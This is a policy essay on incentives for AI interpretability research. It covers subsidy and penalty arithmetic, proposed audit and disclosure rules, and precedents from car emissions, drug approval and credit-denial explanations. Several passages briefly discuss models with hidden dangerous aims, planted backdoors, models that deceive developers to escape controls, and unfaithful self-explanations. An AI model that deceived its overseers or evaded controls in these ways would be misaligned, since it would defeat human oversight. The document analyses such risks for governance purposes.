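Suppose instead that the government offers no subsidy and makes the developer liable for the 4 of harm. If the developer skips the research, it releases the model and pays 4. If it does the research, it loses 7, with 4 from the project and 3 from the delay, so it skips the research. Liability alone would work only if the developer had to pay more than 7 for harm worth 4, and a charge that high would also keep some useful models off the market. With liability of 4 and a subsidy of just over 3, the developer does the research and delays the release.

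Subsidies thus address the spillovers, while liability or a pre-release safety standard addresses the harm to outsiders. There is some evidence that companies respond to the second kind of pressure by innovating. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion et al.) examined car-industry patents across 80 countries and found that firms developed more clean technology and less dirty technology when fuel prices, including taxes, were higher. Firms also tended to keep developing whichever type they had worked on before.

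In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, a temporary subsidy is enough where clean technology can easily replace dirty technology, because clean research eventually becomes profitable. In a variant where clean research can only reduce the pollution from existing machines, the subsidy has to be permanent, and it slows growth by drawing scientists away from improving productivity. Interpretability looks more like the variant, since it makes existing kinds of AI model safer rather than replacing them. If so, a five-year research programme would not solve the problem unless interpretability became profitable enough to continue without a subsidy.

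### Understanding has no meter

The comparison with pollution fails because no instrument measures how well a developer understands its model, whereas a regulator can measure a smokestack's emissions and charge for each tonne. The regulator can count money spent, pages written or features labelled, but all of these can rise while understanding stays the same. The detection rate in a blind audit is the closest thing to a direct measure, but it covers only planted flaws. Amodei opposed requiring internal scans, at least for the time being, partly because it wasn't clear what a law should require of companies.

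It is also harder for a government to charge AI developers for the harm itself than to charge a factory for its smoke. The factory pollutes every day, so the government can bill it every month, but an AI catastrophe may never happen, or may happen once, when no payment can undo it.

Subsidies also have a measurement problem. Jaffe and colleagues complain that agencies resist having their research programmes evaluated, and concede that crude evaluation can favour projects that merely "look good". The right subsidy is also harder to work out for a real project than in the example. The figures 6, 5 and 4 help to compare policies, but nobody could know the equivalent figures for real research in advance. Nelson notes that researchers often didn't even imagine the path their work eventually took, let alone put a probability on it.

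### Real work and token work

A mandate that binds every developer could deal with spillovers without public money. Suppose two rivals each run a project like the one in the example, on different questions, and each can use the other's findings. Each pays 10, gets 6 from its own work and 5 from its rival's, and ends up 1 ahead. Neither would have started alone. This is a good economic argument for requiring research, but it assumes that both developers do the research properly. Each would gain more by filing a cheap report while its rival did the real project.

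Suppose the law requires the project and sets a penalty of 5. A developer that openly refuses pays 5. One that does the real project loses 4, so it prefers the project to refusing. But it can also file a token report, which costs 1 and contains nothing useful. The regulator catches and penalises some share of these reports, called *p* here. On average, a token report costs the developer 1 + 5*p*. The real project is cheaper only if

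4 < 1 + 5*p*, which means *p* > 3/5, or 60 percent.

Now add a subsidy of 2 for real projects. The developer's loss on the real project falls from 4 to 2, and the condition becomes

2 < 1 + 5*p*, which means *p* > 1/5, or 20 percent.

Without the mandate, the developer needed a subsidy of more than 4, so a subsidy of 2 would not have been enough. Combined with the mandate, a subsidy of 2 cuts the detection rate the regulator needs by two-thirds, as long as it is paid only for real work. If the developer can also collect it for token reports, much or all of the benefit disappears.

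| Policy | Cost to developer of real project | Average cost of token report | Share of token reports the regulator must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 5 | 4 | 1 + 5*p* | Over 60% |
| Penalty of 5, subsidy of 2 for real work only | 2 | 1 + 5*p* | Over 20% |
| Penalty of 5, subsidy of 2 for any report, repaid if caught | 2 | 7*p* − 1 | Over 43% |
| Penalty of 5, subsidy of 2 for any report, never repaid | 2 | 5*p* − 1 | Over 60% |
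| Penalty of 10 | 4 | 1 + 10*p* | Over 30% |

Raising the penalty to 30 would lower the share of token reports the regulator must catch to 10 percent. But regulators also penalise real work by mistake, perhaps because an honest project found nothing. If the regulator wrongly penalises 20 percent of real projects, then under the original penalty of 5 a real project costs the developer 5 on average, and refusing outright would be no worse. The regulator must now catch more than 80 percent of token reports to make real work the cheaper choice. A larger penalty helps only if the regulator penalises token work more often than real work, because if it penalises both equally often, the token report is always cheaper by 3.

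Rising costs can also defeat a mandate. Jaffe and colleagues note that the supply of trained researchers grows slowly, so some of the extra spending in a field goes to higher wages. If every developer hires at once and the project's cost rises from 10 to 12, the developer's loss on real work rises from 4 to 6, and it would rather pay the penalty of 5. A subsidy also raises wages, so Jaffe and colleagues suggest paying for training as well.

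A funder that can't tell real work from token work will also waste money, since a company will accept a subsidy for a token report that cost it 1. Grants reduce this risk somewhat because the funder can choose whom to pay. Arrow observes that researchers also work for rewards other than money, and that a contractor's past results affect whether it gets the next contract. Nelson adds that universities are more used than companies to making their findings fully public. A university team that wants to understand a model, and whose reputation depends on doing so, gains little from a token report. However, academia also rewards novelty, which weakens this protection.

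Public money can also improve the regulator's judgment. Watney told the committee that "governance is downstream of technological feasibility", meaning that the standards a government can set depend on what the technology can do. In the example, funding research on how to test interpretability tools would raise *p* by helping the regulator tell real work from token work. That would make a mandate more effective even if the money paid for none of the developers' own projects. If the regulator never mistakes real work for token work but catches only 10 percent of token reports, the developer files a token report even when offered a subsidy of 2. If it catches 70 percent, the developer does the real project without a subsidy.

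## Requiring interpretability: what a rule could ask for

How easily a regulator can catch a token report depends on what the law requires developers to produce. A law could require them to disclose how they used interpretability, run a named analysis, reach a stated detection rate, let outside researchers examine their models, or show by any method that the risk is low. These requirements would encourage different research, and a developer could meet some of them without learning anything about its model.

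### Amodei's case against mandatory scans

In April 2025, Amodei argued that governments should not yet require companies to scan their models' internals, because the practice was still too undeveloped for anyone to write a sensible law about it. He hopes for a scan that, like a medical MRI, would have a high chance of finding many kinds of problem, including a tendency to lie, a drive for power and vulnerability to jailbreaks. He bet strongly that such a scan would exist within 5 to 10 years.

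He instead wanted a law requiring companies to publish their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies would then learn from each other, and the public could see which of them behaved more responsibly.

Timing is a problem for this argument. Amodei also thought that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he called it basically unacceptable to know nothing about how they work. But he bet that the reliable scan would arrive between 2030 and 2035. He suggested that controls on chip exports to China could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability. That would not close a gap of three years or more, but Anthropic would close it if it met its target of detecting most problems by 2027.

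### Disclosing how interpretability was used

A disclosure rule requires a developer to describe its interpretability work but not to do any, so a company that never studied its model's internals could comply by saying so. Such a rule also rewards research for how good it looks to the public.

Disclosure is nonetheless the easiest of the five duties to put into law. Khan (2026), of the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, makes this point in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* about a federal blueprint that OpenAI published in June. She notes that Congress could start from the reports developers already publish and the formats California and the EU already use. But she objects that the developer would write both the safety framework and the report, and decide what to withhold as a trade secret. The blueprint's annual audit would check whether the company followed its own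 framework, not whether the report was complete. She recommends a fixed list of contents, a confidential full copy for the regulator, and someone with authority to settle disputes over redactions.

For interpretability, the list could include the methods the developer used, the version of the model they were used on, their rates of misses and false alarms, and whether any result changed a release decision. The last item is unclear even in Anthropic's reports.

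It is hard to tell whether disclosure has started the competition Amodei hoped for. Anthropic was already committed to interpretability, so its long system cards are weak evidence that publication changes behaviour. By June 2026, Amodei had argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was the right approach while the risks were still vague, but that it was now time for binding regulation.

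Seth and Sankarapu argue, more harshly, that California's law, SB 53, kept the language about catastrophic risk from an earlier bill that the governor vetoed but dropped the means of checking it, such as an outside safety assessment. They also say that the law has no civil penalties, which appears to be a mistake, since Khan describes it as in force with penalties. Their main point doesn't depend on this, because a fine for failing to publish a report gives a company a reason to publish but doesn't help anyone judge whether the report's reasoning is sound.

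### Running a named analysis

A law could go further and name the analysis that developers must run. Inspectors could check compliance easily, because they would only need to confirm that the developer ran it. But the duty would reward work that makes the method cheaper to run and its output tidier, whether or not the method finds anything.

The EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "correctly interpret" its output, but it names no method and, as Seth and Sankarapu point out, sets no standard for how faithful the interpretation must be. They think a developer could technically comply with saliency maps, the kind of picture that barely changed when researchers scrambled the network it was supposed to explain. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) finds more generally that regulators demand transparency without specifying a method.

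A rule that named a more serious method wouldn't necessarily help. Circuit discovery, which has the most mature tools in the field, picks out a small part of the network and presents it as the explanation for some behaviour. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines whether this kind of evidence is good enough to file with a regulator, on the principle that an audit is worth paying for only if two auditors would reach the same conclusion. It finds that they might not, because circuit discovery involves many choices that competent researchers could reasonably make differently, and the resulting explanation changes with them. The disagreement persists after standardising any single choice or fixing the size of the circuit.

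A regulator could try to prescribe every choice. The auditors would then agree, but perhaps only because they had followed the same instructions. Someone would still have to show that the prescribed choices give the right answer.

A method named in a law can also go out of date before the law does. A legislature that had consulted interpretability researchers in 2024 might have named sparse autoencoders. Within a year, Google DeepMind found that a simple probe detected harmful requests better than they did, and its team moved on to other work. Under such a law, developers would still have to pay people to label the autoencoders' features. Amodei reports a similar problem with Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. When the company commits to a rigid list of requirements, he says, those that matter little can easily take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while the list turns out to omit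 some of the biggest risks. These problems could last longer in a law, because a legislature may need years to make a change that a company can make in a few weeks.

A law could leave out the method and refer instead to guidelines that researchers maintain. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* calls for guidelines of this kind, which the field would develop through continuous collaborative review. They would be easier to update than a law, but they would also give whoever wrote them a good deal of influence over what developers spend.

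Amodei's premise that interpretability was too immature to mandate therefore holds up well for circuit analysis, and it also holds for attempts to show that a model contains nothing dangerous. Orgad and colleagues describe verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms as "largely unsolved", even for models whose weights anyone can download, so better access alone would not solve it. The premise is weaker for probes that look for a known hazard, because researchers have measured how often these probes err.

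### Reaching a stated detection rate

A performance standard could set a minimum detection rate. For example, a law could require a developer's checks to find at least 90 percent of the dangerous aims that outsiders plant in copies of its model, with false alarms on no more than 5 percent of clean copies. This would reward tools that find the planted aims, and the developer could use a behavioural test, a probe or a method nobody has invented yet.

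Seth and Sankarapu, who work at the company Lexsi Labs, have written the most detailed plan for something like this. They first surveyed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks from around the world, comparing the model access that each one's evidence would require with the access that independent evaluators usually get. Each of the 21 had a mismatch on at least one of the claims it covered. However, Seth and Sankarapu checked only four against the original legal text, and deciding what access a vague law implies takes a lot of judgement.

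They don't think interpretability is mature enough yet to fill the gap that behavioural tests leave, so they propose a voluntary pilot. The developer first makes a claim that someone can score, such as that its model reliably refuses detailed requests for help with biological weapons. It then supplies three kinds of evidence:

- a probe that recognises such requests from the model's internal activity
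- an experiment called activation patching, which swaps in activity from a different input to find the components that refusal depends on
- a comparison showing that the relevant structure appeared during safety training rather than earlier

An outside verifier reruns all of this in a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that keeps the weights hidden. The amount of computing is fixed in advance, perhaps at one day on a single high-end chip. The verifier publishes the outcome even if the evidence fails.

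An independent body sets minimum scores that the developer and verifier can't negotiate down. The probe must score at least 0.95 on the scale where DeepMind's probe scored 0.999. Disabling the components must shift the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations. A company and an auditor could already sign a contract on these terms, so it is now possible to say what a law should ask for.

A law should state the detection rate and the false alarm rate directly, because a probe could meet the 0.95 floor, by ranking harmful requests above harmless ones 95 percent of the time, and still miss half of the harmful ones. Suppose the probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests form two bell curves of equal width. If the developer sets the alarm to go off for only 1 percent of harmless requests, a probe that scores 0.95 catches half of the harmful ones. It catches about 85 percent if the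 developer tolerates false alarms on 10 percent of harmless requests. A probe that scores 0.999 catches about 98 percent at the 1 percent setting.

The pilot is also poorly suited to the claims that motivated it, because it covers only claims that a verifier can score on a set of test cases. One such claim is that a model refuses to help with biological weapons, but a behavioural test can also check much of this by making the requests. The pilot doesn't cover the claim that a model has no hidden aim of any kind, because a verifier can't score that claim on test cases.

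Seth and Sankarapu discuss five objections and say the strongest is that officials could trust weak evidence too much. A probe can work well, and disabling a component can have the predicted effect, even if researchers haven't found what actually keeps the model safe. Officials might then trust the result more than an equally weak behavioural test because it looks like a causal explanation.

They reply that no single kind of evidence decides the outcome, and that agreement among three kinds gives more assurance than any one of them. They add that if the pilot shows the evidence can't be made reproducible, governments should narrow the safety claims they demand rather than write a weak substitute into law.

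The first part is only partly convincing. The developer supplies all three kinds of evidence, and the verifier reruns the developer's own code. Matching results would show that the developer calculated them correctly, but not that a second team making its own reasonable choices would have reached the same conclusion, which is the problem *Explanation Multiplicity* identifies. Seth and Sankarapu also acknowledge that a developer could train a model to produce tidy internal patterns unrelated to its safety. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) still lists as an open research question whether several lie detectors together can outperform a single probe. Verifiers who chose their own analyses and planted their own flaws would provide a better check, though a more expensive one.

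The second part of the reply is stronger, but it works only because the pilot is voluntary, so researchers can abandon it if it fails. If a legislature had already put the 0.95 floor into law, companies that met it would be compliant and would have a strong reason to defend it.

Model size is a further obstacle. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller patching experiments can run in secure enclaves today on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Full patching on models with more than 405 billion weights is not yet feasible in enclaves, and developers may refuse to hand over the version of a model from before safety training. Seth and Sankarapu hope to see one EU filing by 2028 that includes a certificate from a 72-hour audit.

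A proposed "Interpretability Readiness Level" certificate for the UK would attach much higher stakes to a similar test. The proposal is an unsigned project outline, not a bill, and is useful mainly as an illustration. No company could offer a model above a high-risk threshold to British users without the certificate. To get it, the company would have to show causal control over the model's riskiest components and pass checks for deception, in hidden tests that change regularly. If the evidence were incomplete or open to gaming, the regulator would refuse the certificate, and the company would have to offer a weaker model or block British users.

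The outline sets no pass marks. With today's methods, a strict certificate might keep every leading model out of the country, and the government would then face great pressure to lower the standard. This is the usual risk of technology forcing, which means setting a standard that existing technology can't meet.

### Giving outside researchers access

A rule could require developers to give outside researchers access to their models. The researchers would choose what to study, so they could pursue questions the developer would rather avoid, and the government wouldn't have to define success in advance. But access doesn't guarantee that competent researchers will use it or have the money to do the work.

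The law would have to define access carefully. Outsiders might be able to send a model questions, read its documentation, observe its internal activity, or examine its weights and training data. According to Seth and Sankarapu, organisations that test models under voluntary agreements, such as METR and Apollo Research, mostly do so by sending them questions. The European Commission's powers under the AI Act to request access to general-purpose models were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). How useful these powers are for interpretability depends largely on whether the Commission asks for access to a model's internals or only for a way to send it questions.

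Developers resist giving out weights because a thief could copy the model. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), who work at the company Martian, suggest a way around this in *Position*. They want every developer that releases a leading model to be required to release a small "analog" of it openly within one to three months. The analog would have between 0.5 and 5 percent as many weights as the large model. It would use the same training data and a similar design, and would also learn by imitating the large model, a process called distillation.

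Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion weights would cost about $93,000 to produce and host, or about 0.1 percent of what a leading model costs to train. The developer would in effect pay for a public good, since any university or rival could study the analog. Upadhyay and colleagues cite Meta's openly released Llama models as a precedent. Researchers have used those models to develop safety or interpretability tools in more than 60 peer-reviewed studies.

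The proposal depends on findings carrying over from the small model to the large one, and there is some evidence that they do. In one experiment, led by a co-author of the proposal, researchers planted a backdoor in a model with half a billion weights, so that a trigger made it misbehave. They found a steering direction that stopped this, then translated it for models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights. In those larger models, the translated direction cut the trigger's success rate from nearly 100 percent to under 5 percent. Another team moved steering directions from models with 1 or 3 billion weights to one with 8 billion.

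In these experiments, the larger model was at most eight times the size of the smaller one, but under the proposed size cap, a leading model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. Upadhyay and colleagues admit that behaviours unique to the largest models might not appear in small ones. Distillation also makes safety claims harder to support, because it teaches the analog to imitate the large model's behaviour, and an aim hidden in the large model might never reach the analog. Researchers could study the analog thoroughly, find nothing wrong, and still know little about the model people are using.

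Timing also limits the proposal, because an analog released a month after the large model can't inform the decision to release the large model. The analog could still be a cheap way to help researchers develop methods, which they would then have to test on the large model.

### Showing low risk by any method

The broadest duty requires a developer to show that its model is safe enough but lets it choose the method. Several current proposals come close to this. According to *Transparency, copyright, security*, a summary by the law firm Kennedys, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires a provider to be able to demonstrate why the risks from its model are acceptable. The code is voluntary, and providers may show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways.

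The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would treat mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A more useful model could therefore carry more risk and still be acceptable. The most capable models have the largest expected benefits, so they might face the loosest limit. The bill would also let the Commerce Department issue emergency orders suspending a model's deployment, as Whitford (2026) reports in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*.

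Amodei now favours stronger rules. In his June 2026 essay, he compares AI models to aircraft, which need an authority's approval before they fly. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published with the essay, turns this into a legislative proposal. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and engage an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the report.

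Neither document mentions interpretability. Fourteen months earlier, Amodei had wanted companies to disclose how they used interpretability to test their models, but the framework's list of required disclosures omits this. The evaluator would receive the full risk report, access to the developer's most capable models and reasonable answers to questions. The framework doesn't specify whether access includes the models' weights or internal activity.

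The omission doesn't prove that Anthropic has lost confidence in interpretability. It fits Amodei's warning about rigid lists, and it avoids writing the wrong method into law. But the framework isn't entirely neutral, because it requires developers to describe their capability evaluations, which are behavioural tests. It also makes loss of control one of the four dangers, the one where hidden aims matter most. Khan notes that nobody has an accepted way to measure loss of control. Developers will probably use the tests they already have.

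Much then depends on what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Under the EU code, the provider has to make the case, so in principle unresolved doubt counts against the provider. OpenAI's blueprint would instead favour release. Khan explains that a government body would evaluate each model first but couldn't block its release, and that the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline.

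Anthropic's framework falls in between. The agency could act if the developer's assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. An evaluator who couldn't tell wouldn't meet that condition, but the agency could also act if the evaluator lacked the time or access for a proper evaluation. An evaluator could say it couldn't judge the risk of losing control without seeing the model's internal activity, and the agency could then stop the developer from deploying further models until the developer provided that access. Interpretability could become part of the regime this way if the agency read "access" broadly.

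Another provision would require developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives them to escape their controls. They would have 15 days from discovering the deception or facts that point to it. This may discourage developers from looking for deception, because a company that never examines its model's internals will discover fewer cases and so have less to report. Pairing the reporting duty with a duty to search would remove this incentive.

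A developer that bears the burden of proof will still choose the cheapest evidence the regulator accepts. How much such a rule advances interpretability depends on how strict the limit is. Take the earlier example, in which 5 percent of new models have a dangerous aim and a check wrongly flags 10 percent of sound ones. Suppose a developer has a behavioural test that finds 58 percent of such aims and could build an internal scan that finds 70 percent.

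| Evidence | Chance that a cleared model is flawed | Meets a 3% limit? | Meets a 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural test alone | 2.4% | Yes | No |
| Internal scan alone | 1.7% | Yes | No |
| Both, if their misses and false alarms are unrelated | 0.8% | Yes | Yes |
| Both, if the test also misses everything the scan misses | 1.9% | Yes | No |

The behavioural test alone meets a 3 percent limit, so the developer has no regulatory reason to build the scan. To meet a 1 percent limit, the developer needs both the test and the scan. If the behavioural test catches nothing that the scan would miss (last row), using both is slightly worse than using the scan alone, because the test flags more sound models without finding any more flawed ones.

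No internal tool in AuditBench did as well as the scan in this example, or even as well as the best behavioural test. If those results carry over to commercial models, a developer facing a 1 percent limit today would probably first look for another behavioural test or restrict what its model can do. Interpretability would become worth paying for if it caught flaws that behavioural tests miss, or if regulators followed Seth and Sankarapu's advice to stop accepting behavioural tests as proof that a model has no hidden aim.

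Anthropic's framework doesn't require anyone to measure which row of the table applies, but it proposes public or pooled funding for independent evaluators, who could measure this.

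## What past requirements brought about

A legislature might speed up interpretability by requiring it. If developers couldn't sell a model without a reliable check of its internals, they would have a strong reason to invent one. Governments have tried this approach, called technology forcing, before. The US Congress required car makers to cut exhaust emissions by far more than the cars then on sale could manage, drug companies to prove that their products worked, and lenders to explain why they refused credit. The car and drug laws changed those industries. The duty to explain, which Europe later adopted in its own form, produced many explanations that nobody could check.

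### Cars that had to be 90 percent cleaner

Until 1970, federal limits on car exhaust were based on what manufacturers could already do. Progress was slow, and in 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest car makers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (Leventhal, 1973).

Congress then changed its approach with *Public Law 91-604* (1970), which amended the Clean Air Act and required cars of the 1975 model year to emit at least 90 percent less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel than the 1970 limits allowed. Nitrogen oxides had to fall by 90 percent in the 1976 model year. Companies could use any method to meet the limits. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had 180 days to set the limits and the test procedure. Each car sold without a certificate was a separate offence, with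 a fine of up to $10,000, which was more than almost any new car cost at the time.

The law's one exception let a manufacturer apply for a year's delay if it had tried in good faith to meet the limits and could show that effective technology wasn't available. Five applied in the spring of 1972. The EPA had results from 500 test cars, and Leventhal notes that only one met the limits. None had run for 50,000 miles, the distance over which the limits applied. The National Academy of Sciences, which was studying feasibility for Congress, reported that the technology was not yet available, although the larger companies might manage it in time. The EPA refused the delay, the companies went to court, and the court sent the case back to the agency. EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973) then set looser interim limits for 1975.

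In 1977 Congress delayed the limits again, moving the full limit for unburned fuel to 1980 and the limits for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides to 1981 (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso, 2007, *Innovation and Technology Policy*). It also raised the limit for nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile, which lowered the required cut from 90 percent to about 75 percent.

Even so, the interim limits were strict enough to put catalytic converters in most new American cars. None had one in 1974, and more than 80 percent did in 1975, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). The converter passes exhaust over metals such as platinum, which help burn off carbon monoxide and leftover fuel. A three-way version that also removes nitrogen oxides followed in 1981. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues calculate in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*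 that new US vehicles now emit over 99 percent less pollution per mile than they did when standards began in 1967.

Whether the 1970 act created new knowledge depends on what was already known, and accounts differ. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2016) describes the act as setting limits that no existing technology could meet. But a 1979 case study for the U.S. Department of Transportation traces the three-way converter to research by car makers and chemical firms in the 1950s. The National Research Council defines a technology-forcing standard as one that requires technology not yet in wide commercial use but already shown to work at experimental or pilot scale.

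Mass production still took invention. The three-way converter works only if the engine keeps the mixture of air and fuel within a narrow range, so engineers had to add oxygen sensors and onboard computers. Lee and colleagues report, from their earlier work on patents, that the regulation increased innovation. The 1970 law is good evidence that a mandate can speed up engineering from a known starting point, but not that it can supply the starting point.

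The law also had a useful side effect. Since 1969 a legal settlement had barred car makers from sharing research on pollution controls, so nobody knew what the best technology could do. *Establishing the State of the Art*, a history of the period, argues that the EPA found out by holding hearings and assessing the companies' technology between 1972 and 1975. AI developers also keep much of their internal research private. A release rule that made them argue for exemptions in public could reveal some of it, even if the government granted the exemptions.

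### Why converters arrived before airbags

In the same year, a federal safety rule also required the same companies to install automatic crash protection, which in practice meant airbags, for front seats by July 1973 and for all seats a year later. Airbags did not become compulsory for nearly 20 years. In *Experiments in technology forcing*, Gerard and Lave (2007) argue that politics and the regulatory process explain the gap, rather than differences in cost or complexity. Car makers needed an act of Congress to delay the exhaust limits for long, whereas the safety agency could postpone its own rule.

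Lee and colleagues think this account treats the technology too much as a black box, because it assumes that car makers had workable versions of both devices by the mid-1970s and overlooks how closely they had to work with suppliers to turn a device into a reliable system. The objection is fair, but Gerard and Lave's point can still hold, since a company that expects a postponement has less reason to start that difficult work with its suppliers.

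Car makers also seem to have differed in how far they believed in the penalty. Hudson, in *Regulator credibility*, quotes a summary of Gerard and Lave's 2005 study of the exhaust limits, *Implementing Technology-Forcing Policies*. According to that summary, General Motors and Ford invested heavily, while Chrysler may have held back because it doubted that regulators would enforce the law. Chrysler had some grounds for doubt, because few politicians would have let a fine shut down the car industry. Leventhal observed that about 28 percent of American workers outside farming earned their living from the industry and its products. *Technology Forcing*, a 1990 commentary, argues more generally that companies facing an excessive rule can count on somebody to relieve them of it.

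California's attempt to require zero-emission cars went worse, because manufacturers saw no affordable way to comply. Hart (2018) reports in *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* that the state's 1990 rule led to a decade of lobbying and lawsuits but little new vehicle development. California had to scale the rule back.

### Proof that drugs work

In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe, Congress tightened the rules for new medicines. Companies already had to show that a drug was safe. Now they also had to provide "substantial evidence" that it worked, which the law defined as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. Without that evidence, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused approval and the company couldn't sell the drug. The FDA also reviewed drugs it had approved since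 1938, and by 1984 it had judged roughly 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective.

Controlled trials already existed when Congress required them. In such a trial, researchers give the drug to one group of patients and a placebo or an older treatment to a comparable group, then compare the results. Britain's Medical Research Council had published a famous one in 1948, which randomly assigned tuberculosis patients to receive streptomycin or not. Congress made companies pay for trials they had often skipped, and the trials spread because no product could reach the market without them. But the FDA did not define "well-controlled" in regulations until 1970.

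The controlled trial that Congress required is a way of testing treatments, so it works even for drugs that nobody has thought of yet. Writing sparse autoencoders into law would be a mistake because it would require one particular tool rather than a way of testing tools. The closest equivalent for interpretability would be a law that required blind audits and let developers use any tool.

A trial also shows whether a drug works without showing why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. A drug trial is equivalent to a behavioural test of an AI model, so a mandate that copied the 1962 law could give the public much better evidence about these models without advancing interpretability.

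Companies introduced fewer new drugs after the drug law passed. They averaged 42 new chemical entities (drugs whose active ingredient nobody had sold before) a year between 1951 and 1962, and 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, attributed the decline to the cost of complying. He estimated that patients lost far more from effective drugs that never reached the market than they saved by not buying useless ones, and that the net effect was like a tax of 5 to 10 percent on all drug purchases.

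Critics replied that the fall might have had other causes, such as a shortage of promising compounds or greater caution after thalidomide. Economists tried to separate these causes from the law's effect by comparing the United States with Britain, which had no such efficacy rule in the 1960s. New drugs per unit of research spending fell in Britain too, though less steeply, so the law probably explains part of the decline. Critics also objected that Peltzman judged what drugs were worth partly by what people paid for them, when Congress had acted because doctors and patients often couldn't judge their worth. According to an essay in the Cato Institute's archive, policy experts gave such studies an exceedingly chilly reception, and the balance of risk and benefit depends on values that are hard to quantify.

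None of these replies removes the concern. Requiring proof of safety before release would delay good AI models along with bad ones, and the public would never know what benefits it had missed.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

Laws that require explanations are the nearest precedent for an interpretability mandate. In 1976 Congress gave Americans a right to the specific reasons when a lender turns them down. The lender normally has 30 days to respond, and an applicant who sues can win punitive damages of up to $10,000 on top of compensation for any losses. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions, and regulators can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover.

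These penalties are large enough to take seriously, but it is hard to tell whether a company has complied, because a decision can have several defensible explanations. This can happen even with a very simple model. A hypothetical lender scores applicants by subtracting twice their debts from their income, both in thousands of dollars, and lends to anyone who scores at least 35. One applicant has an income of 40 and debts of 10, so she scores 20 and is refused. To find the main reason, the lender compares her with other people.

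| Comparison group | Average income | Average debts | Effect of her income on her score | Effect of her debts on her score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 52 | 11 | −12 | +2 | Income too low |
| Applicants who only just passed | 45 | 5 | −5 | −10 | Debts too high |

Both calculations are correct, and the official US commentary on credit notices allows either comparison. But the applicant would act differently depending on which letter she got.

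A neural network makes this worse, because its score isn't a simple sum of parts. Tools such as SHAP and LIME estimate how much each input contributed to the score, but their results also depend on choices such as the comparison group or the size of the neighbourhood around the applicant. Legal demand and public money, including DARPA's explainable AI programme, both helped to develop the field.

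Sebastian Bordt and colleagues examined what this means for the law in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). They call a context adversarial when the party giving an explanation and the party receiving it have conflicting interests, as a lender and a rejected applicant do. The lender chooses the model, the explanation tool and the tool's settings. Because no single explanation is the true one, the lender can pick whichever makes its decision look most reasonable, and the applicant can't prove that explanation wrong. An outside examiner with access to the model could check the explanation, but could also test the model directly and so wouldn't need the explanation.

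A developer that wants to release a model and a regulator that may block the release are also in an adversarial context. The argument therefore applies to any mandate that lets developers write their own account of what their model is doing. It applies much less to evidence that outsiders produce, such as a blind audit.

Some explanations fail more basic tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018, revised 2020), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, reports the experiment in which saliency maps barely changed when a network's weights were randomized. It also describes a test on networks trained on images with shuffled labels, which left nothing sensible to learn. A faithful map should change completely in both tests. Maps from some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, still looked much like the output of a program that traces edges. Other methods, including plain gradients and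 Grad-CAM, passed.

Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the model, not that the map is right. Still, the test was easy for anyone to run, and it separated methods that had looked equally convincing. The laws that created demand for explanations included no such test.

Legislators haven't fully closed this gap. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) finds that few regulations define a sufficient explanation and most don't specify how to evaluate one. It also cites research in which lay people trusted explanations that were faithful to the model, while experts trusted explanations that matched what they already believed. That is worrying if expert reviewers are supposed to be the safeguard. The EU's Court of Justice did make the GDPR duty more exact in February 2025, ruling that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a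 form the person can understand, and that handing over a formula isn't enough. The ruling legally requires explanations to be truthful, but regulators still have no agreed way to measure whether they are.

A chatbot can now produce a fluent reason for anything it does, at almost no cost. That reason can fail to reflect the computation behind its answer, which *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists as a known failure. The explanations would sound better today than in 2018, and a law that only required explanations would be easier to satisfy.

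### What separated the cases

The mandates that worked had a result that regulators could measure, a method within reach, and a penalty that companies believed in.

| Requirement | Measurable result | Method within reach | Believable penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaust limits, 1970 | Grams per mile | Yes, in laboratories | For most companies | Converters in 1975, full limits five to six years late and one of them eased |
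| Airbags, 1970 | Forces on a crash dummy | Probably | No, the agency could postpone | Compulsory after nearly 20 years |
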